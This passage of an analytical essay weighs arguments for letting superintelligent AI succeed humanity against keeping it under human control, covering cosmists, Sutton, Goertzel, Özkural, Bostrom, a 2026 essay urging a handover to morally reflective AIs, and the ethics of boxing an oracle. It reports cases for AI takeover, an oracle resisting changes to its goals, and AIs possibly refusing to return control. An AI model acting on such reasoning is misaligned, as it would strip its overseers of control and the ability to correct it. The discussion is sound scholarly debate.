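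Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, thinks the idea spreads because it is comforting. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he points out that many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and that almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Believing that human extinction is a noble step in cosmic history resolves that conflict. A commenter objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs by their psychology before answering their arguments, and that one could write much the same post about people who worry about AI safety. The objection is fair, and an idea that comforts people can still be true.

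### Greater minds and greater value

The central cosmist argument can be put like this:

1. What matters in the world is consciousness, understanding and the like, whether or not they are found in humans.
2. A superintelligence could have, or create, far more of these than humanity ever will.
3. It is better to bring about more of what matters than less.
4. So people should let such minds shape the future, even at humanity's expense.

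Samuel reports that at the New York symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He asked, if AI could carry the flame much further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, shouldn't we let it?

De Garis's comparison with the stars adds less to the argument than it seems to, because an artilect the size of an asteroid would also be negligible beside a galaxy. If being small and short-lived made humans unimportant, it would make artilects unimportant too. The argument therefore has to rest on what minds are like rather than their size.

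Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is effective against Sutton's invitation to take the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. But a cosmist could agree with Samuel and add that conscious machines, of which there might be a great many, would be valuable to themselves too. Samuel's reply leaves open how much weight other minds should get.

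Yudkowsky and Soares accept the first premise. They say they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, and they think humanity should build a superintelligence someday. They dispute the second premise as a prediction about the first superintelligence anyone manages to build. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not want a universe full of flourishing minds. Soares tells a story in which an AI burns every human for fuel, dismantles the stars of young alien civilisations, and uses the resources to put on endless puppet shows. No two of the puppets' utterances are alike, so the result is complex, but nobody is there to watch. (Whether greater wisdom would give a machine better goals than this is a separate dispute.)

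They also describe a "cosmic paradox of tolerance". Someone who wants a future full of strange and varied civilisations has a reason not to give absolute power to a mind that does not value variety, because that mind would use its head start to make everywhere the same.

Their conclusion is that even a cosmist should want to wait, and some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a future shaped by a worthy AI has an enormous value V, and every other outcome is negligible by comparison. If developers rush, the first superintelligence turns out to be worthy with probability *p*. If they first learn much more about such minds, the probability is *q*, but there is a risk *r* that civilisation collapses in the meantime and never builds one. Rushing is worth *p* × V, and waiting is worth

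(1 − *r*) × *q* × V.

Both expressions are multiplied by V, so the size of the prize doesn't affect which is larger and isn't a reason to hurry. With invented figures of 10 per cent for *p*, 50 per cent for *q* and 20 per cent for *r*, waiting is worth 0.4V and rushing 0.1V. The calculation leaves out any loss from the delay itself, but a century is very little to someone who thinks in billions of years. A cosmist who wants to hurry has to believe either that waiting would hardly improve the odds or that collapse is very likely.

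The step from the third premise to the conclusion also has a gap. If great minds are valuable, that is a reason, perhaps a strong one, to create them, but not to put them in charge of people who already exist, unless the two cannot live side by side. De Garis's Terrans hoped artilects might leave the planet in search of bigger things. Yudkowsky and Soares would like humans or their descendants to share the universe with "fantastically beautiful and alien new civilizations". A cosmist who says sharing the universe isn't enough needs to explain what would be lost by leaving humans one planet out of so many.

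### Preferring humans as a prejudice

In 2015 Google co-founder Larry Page argued with Elon Musk about the future of AI. According to a *New York Times* account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that if so, humanity was doomed. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

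The accusation relies on an analogy with racism. Racists give some people's interests less weight because of a trait that has nothing to do with how much those people can suffer or feel pleasure. Being made of silicon seems to be the same sort of trait. If a machine could feel as much as a person does, giving its interests less weight merely because it is a machine would seem arbitrary too.

The comparison with racism is a good argument for taking the interests of conscious machines seriously, but a bad one for letting them take over. Even Kulveit, who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, concedes that it is unsound to flatly deny that AIs could matter morally. But people who oppose racism want equal treatment, and they would be appalled by the suggestion that the most capable race should take over the earth. Page pictures the best intelligence winning the contest for resources, which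 is closer to that suggestion than anything Musk is reported to have said.

People can want to constrain a superintelligence without disliking its species. Most would also object to giving unlimited power to one person, particularly one whose motives nobody understood. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point in a 2025 interview with Sutton, who had suggested that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel answered that the Nazis were human, and that if we knew the next generation would be Nazis, we would worry about handing them power.

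The charge of prejudice is stronger against an extreme version of human supremacism, which holds that any human interest, however trivial, outweighs any interest a machine might have. Letting a feeling machine suffer for a year to save a person a minute's work would need justification. So would building a mind that can suffer and then confining it for human convenience, though whether an oracle could be wronged in this way depends on what kind of thing it is.

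### The next step of evolution

Cosmists often present succession as the latest stage of a long natural process. De Garis described humanity as a stepping stone to the next stage of evolution. Landymore cites the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Sutton told Patel that the universe passes through four great stages, from dust to stars, then planets, then life, and now designed entities. In his account, plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. AIs are designed, so their makers can understand them and change them at will, and the AIs may go on to design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this last stage.

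Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, appeals to thermodynamics. In a passage Kulveit quotes, Verdon writes that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and convert it into entropy, and that his movement aims to help this along. Samuel reports that Verdon calls the movement a "meta-religion" and says it has no particular allegiance to biology.

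Even if all of this is accurate, it only describes what tends to happen, which is often bad. Evolution also produced malaria and parasitic wasps. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than a living forest does, but that is no reason to start one. Sutton points out that most species go extinct, but that doesn't justify causing an extinction, just as the fact that everyone dies doesn't justify murder.

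Landymore finds a tension between the cosmists' view that humanity is expendable and the crucial role they give it in the history of the cosmos, which is to build its own successor. They don't explain why humans have a duty to do this. If human survival has no cosmic importance, the creation of artilects presumably doesn't either.

Sutton's version also undermines the appeal to nature. If the next minds will be designed, their makers must decide which kinds of mind would be good. The appeal to evolution was supposed to settle that question, but natural selection gives the makers no basis for choosing.

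Some cosmists prefer to compare AIs to children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and Sutton asked Price whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Patel accepted the comparison, but said that good parents, while they don't plan their son's presidency, try to raise him to be honest and to refuse to do harm in case he becomes powerful. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

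The comparison also leaves out how little parents have to design, because a human baby is born with a capacity for affection and a body about as fragile as everyone else's. Even proud parents do not usually expect other people to make way for their child.

### If control cannot last

Sutton's main argument doesn't depend on succession being good. He told Patel that it is inevitable, for four reasons:

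1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said it follows that either AIs or humans augmented by AI will take over. Patel agreed with all four points. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who studies what would happen to people after AI reaches general human-level abilities, is not much more hopeful about control. He says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025) that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible way for such a world to respect human interests.

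Critics of the argument mostly attack the word "inevitable". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises leading proponents of AI for treating superintelligence as bound to happen. It cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who is confident that his company knows how to build human-level AI. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argues that people who accept superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and let a small group of technologists decide the future. Slashdot summarised his essay in *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* (2025). O'Sullivan has a point about the word's effect on public debate, but the forecast could still be correct even if it benefits the people who make it.

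The economist Jakub Growiec takes a middle view in *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026). Humans have carried out every technological change so far, so it is strange to say that they have no control. But they decide under heavy constraints, in a world too complicated for anyone to steer freely. His view seems right about Sutton's first premise, since the lack of a world government makes a lasting agreement not to build superintelligence hard, but not impossible, to reach. De Garis was inconsistent on this point, because he had the Cosmists argue that nobody could stop artilects but also predicted a war in which half of humanity would try to stop them.

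Even if Sutton is right that human control will end one day, it doesn't follow that people should give it up now. Medicine is worth having even though everyone eventually dies. A century of human control would cover the lives of everyone now alive and most of their grandchildren, and it would give people time to learn what sort of mind might take over.

Sutton concedes that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel compares the situation with Russia under the last tsar, when things were going badly and a change was coming, but a sensible person would have wanted to know what kind of change before supporting it. Sutton's argument supports a prediction that humans will lose control. It would justify giving up control voluntarily only if nothing people do beforehand will affect what comes next, and Sutton doesn't claim that.

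### Consent, reversibility and partiality

Besides these defensive replies, human supremacists have arguments of their own, including one about consent. De Garis's Terrans complain that the Cosmists would risk everybody's lives for a project that only some people want. Kulveit adds that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery.

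Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this a very important point. If he means it, his position is much closer to Suleyman's than his remarks about the universe suggest, because humans would stay in charge until they agreed to a handover.

One objection is that nobody consented to the Industrial Revolution either, and a rule that required everyone's agreement would forbid almost any change. Societies usually deal with this by letting a majority decide, within limits that protect everyone else, usually including a ban on voting to have the minority killed. Even if the whole world had split 60/40 in favour, as some of de Garis's audiences did, the majority would have had no right to risk the minority's lives.

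Sutton raises a different objection, that control is itself a kind of aggression. He finds it presumptuous for people to insist that the future go their way, and warns against feeling that we should always have things as we like them because we were here first. This has some truth against people who want to decide how the next million years go. But whoever releases a superintelligence with its own goals also decides the future for everyone else, without knowing what that future will be.

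Another argument for constraint is that humanity could hand over control later if it came to think it should, but might never get it back once it had. Kulveit notes how little anyone understands about consciousness, meaning and value, and warns that replacing humanity might destroy things we have not yet learned to recognise. He thinks that a wiser future humanity choosing to step aside after long reflection would be very different from us stumbling into replacement now. He also argues that extinction would betray the generations who struggled to get us here. That is less convincing, since our ancestors also wanted many things that their descendants have rightly given up.

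Waiting also has risks. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks public arguments about AI into chains of reasoning, found five speakers who argued that superintelligence would help humanity survive threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Four said that machines could carry life from Earth, or a human legacy, to other worlds. These are reasons to want the technology, but they have little bearing on whether it should be free to choose its own goals. A constrained system that could cure a plague would address most of the worry about pathogens.

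This argument also poses a problem for human supremacists, because constraints can be permanent too. If builders locked a superintelligence into serving the values of people alive today, later generations might be unable to change those values. Yudkowsky and Soares call a future stuck with twenty-first-century values "outright dystopian", and ask readers to imagine that morality had frozen thousands of years ago. The risk of an irreversible mistake is therefore a reason to keep humans able to change their minds, but a poor reason to make human rule permanent.

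The last argument is that people may favour their own kind without proving that it deserves to win. A mother who pulls her own child out of a burning house does not have to show that her child is worth more than the neighbour's. Philosophers call this partiality, and most moral traditions allow some of it. If partiality toward humanity is also allowed, the cosmist's demand for an impartial reason to prefer humans is misplaced. Samuel's remark that "we're valuable to us" is an argument of this kind.

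Partiality has an ugly history. Racists and nationalists have also claimed only to be looking after their own. The usual answer is to limit what partiality permits. A mother may save her own child first, but she may not set fire to the neighbours' house to keep her child warm. By the same principle, humans may refuse to create a mind that would displace them, but it is much less clear that they may create one that suffers and then ignore its suffering.

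Anyone can appeal to partiality. A superintelligence could favour its own kind with equal justification, and somebody who cares more about future machines than about people is entitled to those feelings. But such a person may not act on them at everyone else's expense without consent. Partiality gives the rest of humanity a reason to refuse, and the cosmist arguments don't oblige them to agree.

None of this settles what humanity should eventually become. Samuel opposes the successionists but agrees with them that humans will not look the same in a million years. She thinks the common humanist reply, that people should use technology to cure diseases but never to improve the species, is too simple, because humans have always changed themselves. Farming, for example, reshaped our jaws. The line between us and our successors may be hard to draw, as de Garis's Cyborgs illustrate. A human supremacist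 whose grandchildren have computers in their heads will have to decide whose interests count as human.

### Where an oracle fits

An oracle that is purely a predictor would keep humans in charge without having any goals for the world. Its builders would therefore avoid a problem facing the builders of Suleyman's superintelligence, who would have to get its purpose, human well-being, right. Such an oracle should suit a human supremacist, especially one who worries about locking in today's values, because each generation could ask its own questions and act on the answers as it saw fit.

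Cosmists see the same feature as a loss. De Garis's Cosmists want artilects to understand the cosmos, travel through it and reshape it, and an oracle would do only the first. Faggella told *Wired* that his San Francisco event focused on a transition to posthuman life, "not on AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity", as excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. A cosmist might still tolerate an oracle for a while, since a reliable one could help judge whether a proposed successor to humanity is worthy.

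A Terran would see an oracle as a gamble, because it would have an artilect's abilities and its safety would depend on the builders having really left the goals out. A system without preferences would never decide to exterminate anyone, which removes the Terrans' main fear. But they also distrust machines whose workings are too complex to predict, and an oracle could easily be one. Once someone had built an oracle, others would know it was possible, and some would prefer a version that acts.

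Sutton claims that the most intelligent things will end up with the power. That is plausible for agents, which have reasons to seek resources, but an oracle that only predicts and has no goals would not gather power for itself, however intelligent it was. The people who consulted it might gain a great deal of power. Sutton's forecast allows for this, since it includes a takeover by humans whom AI has made more capable.

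Over drinks after the New York symposium, Samuel sat opposite a biologist who was excited about merging humans with AI. The biologist wanted to ask an AI how best to carry out the merger, then "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. Only some people would make it through. The first step uses the AI as an oracle. A human supremacist could agree to that step and refuse the rest, while a Terran would expect somebody to carry out the rest once the AI had answered.

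## Whether a superintelligence left free would choose good goals

Many people who would give a superintelligence free rein expect a mind much wiser than ours to be morally better too. Goals chosen by humans would then only get in its way. Their argument goes like this:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Finding them would move it to act on them.
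4. So constraining its motives would only hold it back.

The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes a similar argument, the "motivating belief objection" to the orthogonality thesis. Some true beliefs may necessarily motivate anyone who holds them. If more intelligent minds hold more true beliefs, a superintelligence must have certain goals and cannot have certain others. The objection is stronger when combined with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to be discovered. A superintelligence devoted to counting sand would then be impossible, because it would learn that other goals were more worthwhile.

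### Whether there is anything to find

Moral anti-realists deny that objective moral facts exist. On their view, "cruelty is wrong" expresses an attitude or a rule that people have adopted, and a machine that disagreed would not be making a factual mistake. A superintelligence could predict exactly which acts people would condemn without sharing their disapproval. Philosophers have long argued over whether moral facts exist without settling the question, so anyone who releases a superintelligence because they accept moral realism is relying on a view that may be false.

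An anti-realist can still hope that all sufficiently thoughtful minds would end up with similar values. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider a related hope, that most people will come to hold an accurate moral view and be motivated to act on it. They think this is unlikely, even with superintelligent advisers. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. Similarly, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so they may agree now only because their views have not had time to diverge. AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, and people who started with different values might end up even further apart without making any factual mistakes. Machines could start with values that differ more than those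 of any two people.

If moral realism is true, there is a better case that a superintelligence would find the moral truths. These are not physical objects, but neither are the truths of mathematics, which it would need to master, so it is hard to see why it could not master ethics too. Many moral disagreements also depend on facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a superintelligence could tell them who is right about those. Bostrom has suggested, in a passage that Moorhouse and MacAskill quote, that even the greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all.

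But nobody can check an ethical claim the way mathematicians can check a proof. Most people now think slavery is wrong, but such moral progress is weak evidence that understanding improves values over time. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that we judge the past by modern values, so history was bound to look like progress. Some of the progress also happened because mistreated groups protested and went on strike, which animals such as chickens cannot do.

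A superintelligence might also be very capable and still never find the moral truths. *The domain of orthogonality* quotes a passage in which Bostrom allows that an agent could be flawless at choosing means to its ends and still lack some faculty it would need to comprehend moral facts fully. Similarly, a colour-blind physicist can know everything about wavelengths without knowing what red looks like, and would be no worse at building bombs.

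### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Most people have at some time failed to do something they knew they ought to do. Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Some think that a moral belief moves only people who already want to be good. Others think that anyone who isn't moved at all by a moral belief hasn't really understood it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a distinction between two ways of being motivated to do good. Suppose Alice wants to help the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she would keep doing so even if she learned that something else was better, philosophers say that she is motivated to do good *de re*. If she wants to do whatever is best, and would drop her present project on learning that it wasn't, she is motivated *de dicto*. The argument for free rein needs a superintelligence that is motivated *de dicto*. A superintelligence that wants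 only to count sand could write an excellent paper proving that sand-counting is worthless and still keep counting, because it doesn't care about the good as such.

The orthogonality thesis might hold even if moral beliefs motivate those who hold them. Bostrom notes in his 2012 paper that an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might also be so alien that it had nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires. One can insist that such an agent would not fully understand morality, but if full understanding includes being motivated by it, it is much less certain that every superintelligence would have that understanding. The argument that a superintelligence would find the moral truths and act on them seems plausible partly because "finding" them means knowing them in one premise and caring about them in the next.

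The conclusion also has a problem. If moral truths motivate every mind that grasps them, whatever it wanted before, then a superintelligence built to serve human interests would grasp them too and change its goals accordingly. Constraints on its motives could not hold it back for long, so a cosmist would have little reason to object to them. But if moral truths motivate only certain kinds of mind, somebody has to make sure that the superintelligence has such a mind, which means shaping its motives.

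### Two oracles with opposite values

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom imagine an oracle that is drawn to the moral truth as it learns more. They ask why a second oracle, programmed to value the opposite, would also be drawn to it.

It is easiest to see the problem if both oracles are agents that maximise expected utility. Let the first have the utility function U and the second −U. They read the same books and become equally good at predicting what will happen, so for any answer *a*,

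EU₂(*a*) = −EU₁(*a*).

Consider two oracles, one that maximizes a utility function U and one that maximizes −U. Each can give a hospital a cure, a useless compound or a recipe for a plague, which U scores at 10, 0 and −10. The first oracle gives the cure, and the second gives the recipe because −U scores it at 10. More intelligence will improve both oracles' predictions, but this only makes the second better at finding the answer that U scores lowest.

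The second oracle would not choose to rewrite its goals either. If it adopted U, it would hand over the cure, an outcome it now scores at −10. It therefore has a reason to refuse the change, no matter how well it understands the case for curing people.

A cosmist can reply that this argument assumes its conclusion, because the second oracle keeps its values only because its design prevents evidence from changing them. Two astronomers who disagree about whether the Earth moves would come to agree if they had enough evidence. If a goal is partly a belief about what is worth doing, evidence could correct it in the same way.

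The reply is fair, and the two oracles don't prove that convergence is impossible. They do show that anyone who believes in convergence has to identify a process by which learning about the world changes a machine's goals. An agent with a fixed utility function has no such process. People appear to have one, since some give up cruel ambitions after thinking hard about them, though others think equally hard and keep them. A trained neural network's goals aren't stored in a separate line of code, so it is harder to predict how learning would affect them.

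### Goertzel on intelligence and goals

Ben Goertzel has long argued that real minds are nothing like the second oracle. In *Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) objects that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible "in principle". He points out that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, your head to rearrange itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, yet nobody worries about that. He argues that the useful question is which goals very intelligent minds are likely to have in the actual universe.

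Goertzel replies that a superintelligence will grow out of systems that people build, teach and use, rather than being picked at random from all possible minds. Its dealings with people will shape it as it changes itself. He also doubts that utility functions describe real minds well, because a person's goals shift constantly and only partly control what the person does. Children become interested in different things as they grow up, rather than only getting better at pursuing what they wanted as toddlers. Goertzel quotes David Weinbaum, a researcher in Brussels, who holds that competence and goals develop together and that nobody can seriously separate them.

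The cosmist's best available reply to the two oracles is therefore that a machine would abandon some goals if it reflected on them. A machine built to please a god would have to reconsider that goal if it concluded that there was no god. One that wanted to be stupid could not stay both intelligent and satisfied. In a 2012 debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then leader of the Singularity Institute, Goertzel argued that a superintelligence was very unlikely to organise itself around a goal as silly as filling the universe with Mickey Mouses.

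But reflection removes a goal only if the goal contains an error, such as a false belief or a contradiction. Counting sand is pointless by human standards, but it contains no such error. Anyone who calls it stupid is judging it by other values, which the sand-counter may not share. Many harmful goals, such as ruling over everyone else, are also coherent.

Goertzel also questions whether an advanced AI would protect its goals. If AIs competed for power, one that could create any successor would have more designs to choose from than one that created only successors with its own goals, so the AIs that guard their goals might lose. This weakens the claim that the second oracle would stay as it was, but it isn't reassuring, because the competition would select for power rather than kindness.

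A decade later, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel conceded that an arbitrarily intelligent mind could in theory have arbitrarily stupid values, but argued that intelligence and values are closely linked in practice. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals do. Goertzel saw a limited version of the same pattern in language models, whose behaviour people can influence through training.

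The evidence from animals is weak. Mammals evolved to feed and protect their young, and this, rather than intelligence, could explain their warmth. Humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they slaughter more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill. The point about language models may even favour the other side, because if training can shape a model's values, a developer could presumably train in bad ones.

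Goertzel has a stronger point when he objects that people go from "this could happen" to "this will probably happen". The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't establish how likely a superintelligence is to be dangerous. But Goertzel doesn't claim that good goals are guaranteed. In his 2015 review, he agrees that an AI free to modify itself will probably abandon its original goals, and partly agrees that its new ones will have little to do with human values. His remedy is to bring up AIs well, through cooperative and useful work with many different people. If he is right about how minds develop, an oracle's early experience would matter a great deal, and its builders would need to know which kinds of experience produce kindness before they let it outgrow its role.

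### Goals that are not centred on humans

Perhaps people could give a superintelligence goals that are good from any point of view, so that it would serve neither humanity nor its own whims. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) looked for goals that any civilised species might accept. He distrusted the plan of building AI around human wishes, because humans contradict one another and greedy people would exploit an obedient machine.

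Özkural considered eleven possible goals, roughly in order of increasing risk. The most promising was to preserve life and culture and spread them through the universe. An AI with this goal might carry living things to barren planets and help young civilisations with their science. But it might also kill a great many humans if they threatened the Earth's biosphere. An AI that maximised the number of free minds could fill the universe with small, identical minds. One that sought only wisdom might torture people to measure how much pain they can stand, and one that sought only to survive would regard every other intelligent being as a threat.

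Özkural's results are awkward for de Garis's Cosmists, who want artilects to understand the universe. Wisdom and intelligence are both on his list of goals. In his account, an AI devoted to intelligence alone would use up the matter and energy of the solar system and spread outwards like a cancer. He had hoped to rank the goals from benevolent to malevolent but found the line between them less clear than he expected. Even a machine that maximised its capital might do some good if other goals and limits restrained it.

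Özkural suggests combining several goals so that none takes over, and aiming them at everyone's benefit rather than the AI's own. For example, the goal might be everyone's survival instead of only the AI's. He would also impose limits that don't depend on the AI's opinion of them. The AI might work within a fixed region of space and with a fixed amount of time and energy, then wait for a new command when these ran out. He calls such a machine semi-autonomous. It is close to a genie, and he would use it to explore planets, grow food or run a city's services.

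Özkural considers a question-answering machine "completely passive" and therefore safe, with no goal except giving the correct answer. That goal matters if it extends to the oracle's accuracy over many questions. His example, a program that tells edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, is certainly harmless, but it isn't used to make plans. He mentions the worry that a politician might ask an oracle how to win an election and follow a sinister plan, but dismisses it as ridiculous science fiction.

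Özkural would therefore let people keep an oracle as it is or turn it into a genie with a budget, but would withhold full autonomy until they were certain of the machine's psychology. He proposes a moral version of the Turing test, but warns that passing it may not be enough and that people must also verify how the machine works inside. He would also forbid AIs to interfere with the activities of other intelligent beings. That rule would need a precise definition of interference, because almost any useful answer from an oracle changes what somebody does.

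### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, looks for a different standard outside humanity. He thinks we probably share the cosmos with a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever is running the simulation if we live in one. An infinite universe would almost certainly contain some candidates. The members of the host may have norms for dealing with one another, just as clubs and countries have norms.

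Bostrom argues that we would have reason to respect the host's norms. In his example, if everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, you should perhaps leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. The host may also know better than we do. If there are moral truths, it would be odd if humans, with their troubled history, were more reliable about them than beings that know more than we do about almost everything else. Bostrom therefore wants any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that is modest, cooperative and respectful of the host's norms.

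This position differs from human supremacism because humans would not insist that their own norms win, and from free rein because they would still have to design the superintelligence to be a good citizen. Bostrom thinks it possible that enlightened minds converge on the same values, but he doesn't rely on it. He expects a superintelligence to follow cosmic norms when that is in its interest. When the reasons are purely moral, he says, whether it complies may depend on whether it is intrinsically motivated to be moral. The argument for free rein has the same problem, since a superintelligence might know what is good without wanting to do it.

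The host, if it exists, has not told us anything. Its norms might be admirable, or they might reflect a deal among the powerful, and Bostrom himself mentions that stronger civilisations might get more votes. Even if people should generally respect the host's norms, they wouldn't have to give up whatever it asked for. Before deferring to it, they would need to know that it exists, what it wants and whether it deserves to get it.

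An oracle could help with these questions, since a superintelligence should be better than we are at working out what cosmic norms require. Bostrom's proposal would then allow the oracle, or a successor, to become a sovereign that obeys those norms. He suggests we could meanwhile save resources until we hear from the host or come closer to its level of knowledge. He also thinks the host would probably dislike any delay that made us much more likely never to build superintelligence. His view is therefore compatible with a limited period of asking questions, but not with a permanent ban on anything beyond an oracle.

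### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

The most direct recent case for letting AIs decide is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026). It argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and change their values for good reasons. It says such AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope when technology is changing very quickly. The essay explicitly favours Faggella's "worthy successor" over permanent human rule.

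Bentham's Bulldog says that if moral realism is true, the AIs should find out what is best and do it. Otherwise, they should look for a compromise among the values that people would hold after careful reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up with one moral theory, 30 per cent with another and 20 per cent with a third, the AIs would decide as if the theories held those shares of the seats in a parliament.

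The essay puts great weight on getting ethics exactly right. Consider two theories about how many people there should be. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while a critical-level theory counts an extra life as good only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, say 10. A world of 1,000 people with a welfare of 2 each is worth 2,000 under totalism, but 1,000 × (2 − 10) = −8,000 under the critical-level theory. A world of 100 people with a welfare of 15 each is worth 1,500 under the first theory and 500 under the second. A totalist would therefore prefer the crowded world, which is worse than having nobody at all under the critical-level theory. A civilisation that filled the galaxies according to the wrong theory could lose nearly everything of value.

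Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible world, and that a future without any moral guidance would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise. On those guesses the unguided future is worth under 1 per cent of the best one. If realism is true, a handover with only a 2 per cent chance of reaching the best world would therefore beat a certain unguided future, even if every failure were worth nothing. The conclusion depends heavily on the guesses. It also leaves out the option of waiting for better odds, as the cosmist case for hurrying does. The essay is mainly about whether to hand over, not when, and it sets six conditions:

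- There is strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming.
- They are good at philosophy and really want to find moral truths.
- They will not lock in their present values.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are far more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions.
- They have already done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company.

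These conditions make the proposal very different from simply releasing a superintelligence. The builders would have to give the superintelligence the desire to do what is right *de dicto*, that is, to do what is right whatever that turns out to be. Even by the essay's account, a handover before they had solved this problem could be disastrous.

For a time, people would consult AI as an oracle when making important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they should eventually move beyond this arrangement, because humans would ignore the most important advice. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop, and most would probably ignore a superintelligence that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. This may well be true, but it is also evidence that learning a moral truth often doesn't change what somebody does.

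The essay compares a human veto over a wise AI to a beginner's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. We know that Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins. To identify an AI that is better at ethics, people would need a way to tell a moral discovery from a persuasive mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests using tests of philosophical skill and surveys of professional philosophers. Philosophers can judge whether an argument is clever and careful, but they disagree about the answers to many questions, including whether there are any moral truths.

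Another suggested safeguard is to require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before they receive power. This would help against a company that had built an AI to serve the company's own interests. The models' agreement would be weaker evidence about moral truth, because developers may train them on similar writing and in similar ways. Bostrom raises the possibility that nearly all failures to give AIs the intended goals produce the same wrong goal. Researchers could learn more by testing the two-oracle argument experimentally. If they trained small systems with deliberately opposite values and the systems still reached the same goals after reflection, the case for convergence would be much stronger.

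The proposal also offers a bargain in which humans might keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs decide what to do with most of the universe. An oracle's successor would then be a sovereign almost everywhere outside the solar system. If the handover happened early, Bentham's Bulldog would like a legal process that let humans take back control. That process would work only if the AIs were still willing to obey it after becoming far more capable than the people invoking it.

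## Whether confining an oracle would wrong it

Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to make the big decisions because the future might then go better. Someone could reject that argument and still object to confining a superintelligence because of what confinement would do to it. This objection assumes that the oracle is a moral patient. A moral patient matters "in its own right, for its own sake", a phrase that *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) takes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A dog is a moral patient, but any care a painting deserves is for the sake of the people who value it.

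Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Thinking inside the box* that it would be cruel to confine an oracle and keep resetting it if it can suffer. Its builders might make it enjoy its situation, but most people would be horrified by a slaveholder who altered slaves' minds to make them enjoy slavery. The three still think confining an oracle for a set period may be the lesser evil.

The comparison with slavery is inexact because slaveholders override the wishes of people who already want to be free, whereas an oracle could love answering questions from the start and never want anything else. Creating such a mind might still be wrong, but for different reasons than confining one that wants to leave.

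### Confining a mind that wants to leave

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *We Shouldn't "Box" Superintelligent AIs* that if a superintelligence has whatever gives human beings their full rights, boxing it would be as bad as the treatment of Truman in the film *The Truman Show*. Truman grows up on the set of a television programme without knowing it, and the crew go to great lengths to stop him leaving. The superintelligence's keepers would be imprisoning someone who had done nothing wrong. If they also put it in a fake world to see how it behaved, they would be deceiving it and invading its privacy, and staging a disaster for it might be psychological abuse.

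Much of this applies to secret tests rather than to confinement, since an oracle's keepers could tell it where it is and why. But they might reset it after every question, which has no equivalent in human prisons. If a reset returns the oracle to its state that morning, the loss resembles a day's amnesia. The loss is more like death if the reset erases plans and attachments formed over years, or if nobody ever restarts the oracle.

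Schwitzgebel accepts that people may sometimes lock up the innocent to protect others, as in a pandemic quarantine. He would allow confining an AI only when the risks are very large, and only by government agencies answerable to courts that recognise the AI's possible rights. A superintelligence that might kill everyone is a larger risk than an infected traveller. But nobody chose to infect the traveller, while the people who confine an oracle may be the ones who decided to build it. Schwitzgebel concludes that anyone unwilling to accept the risk of treating such a mind properly shouldn't create it.

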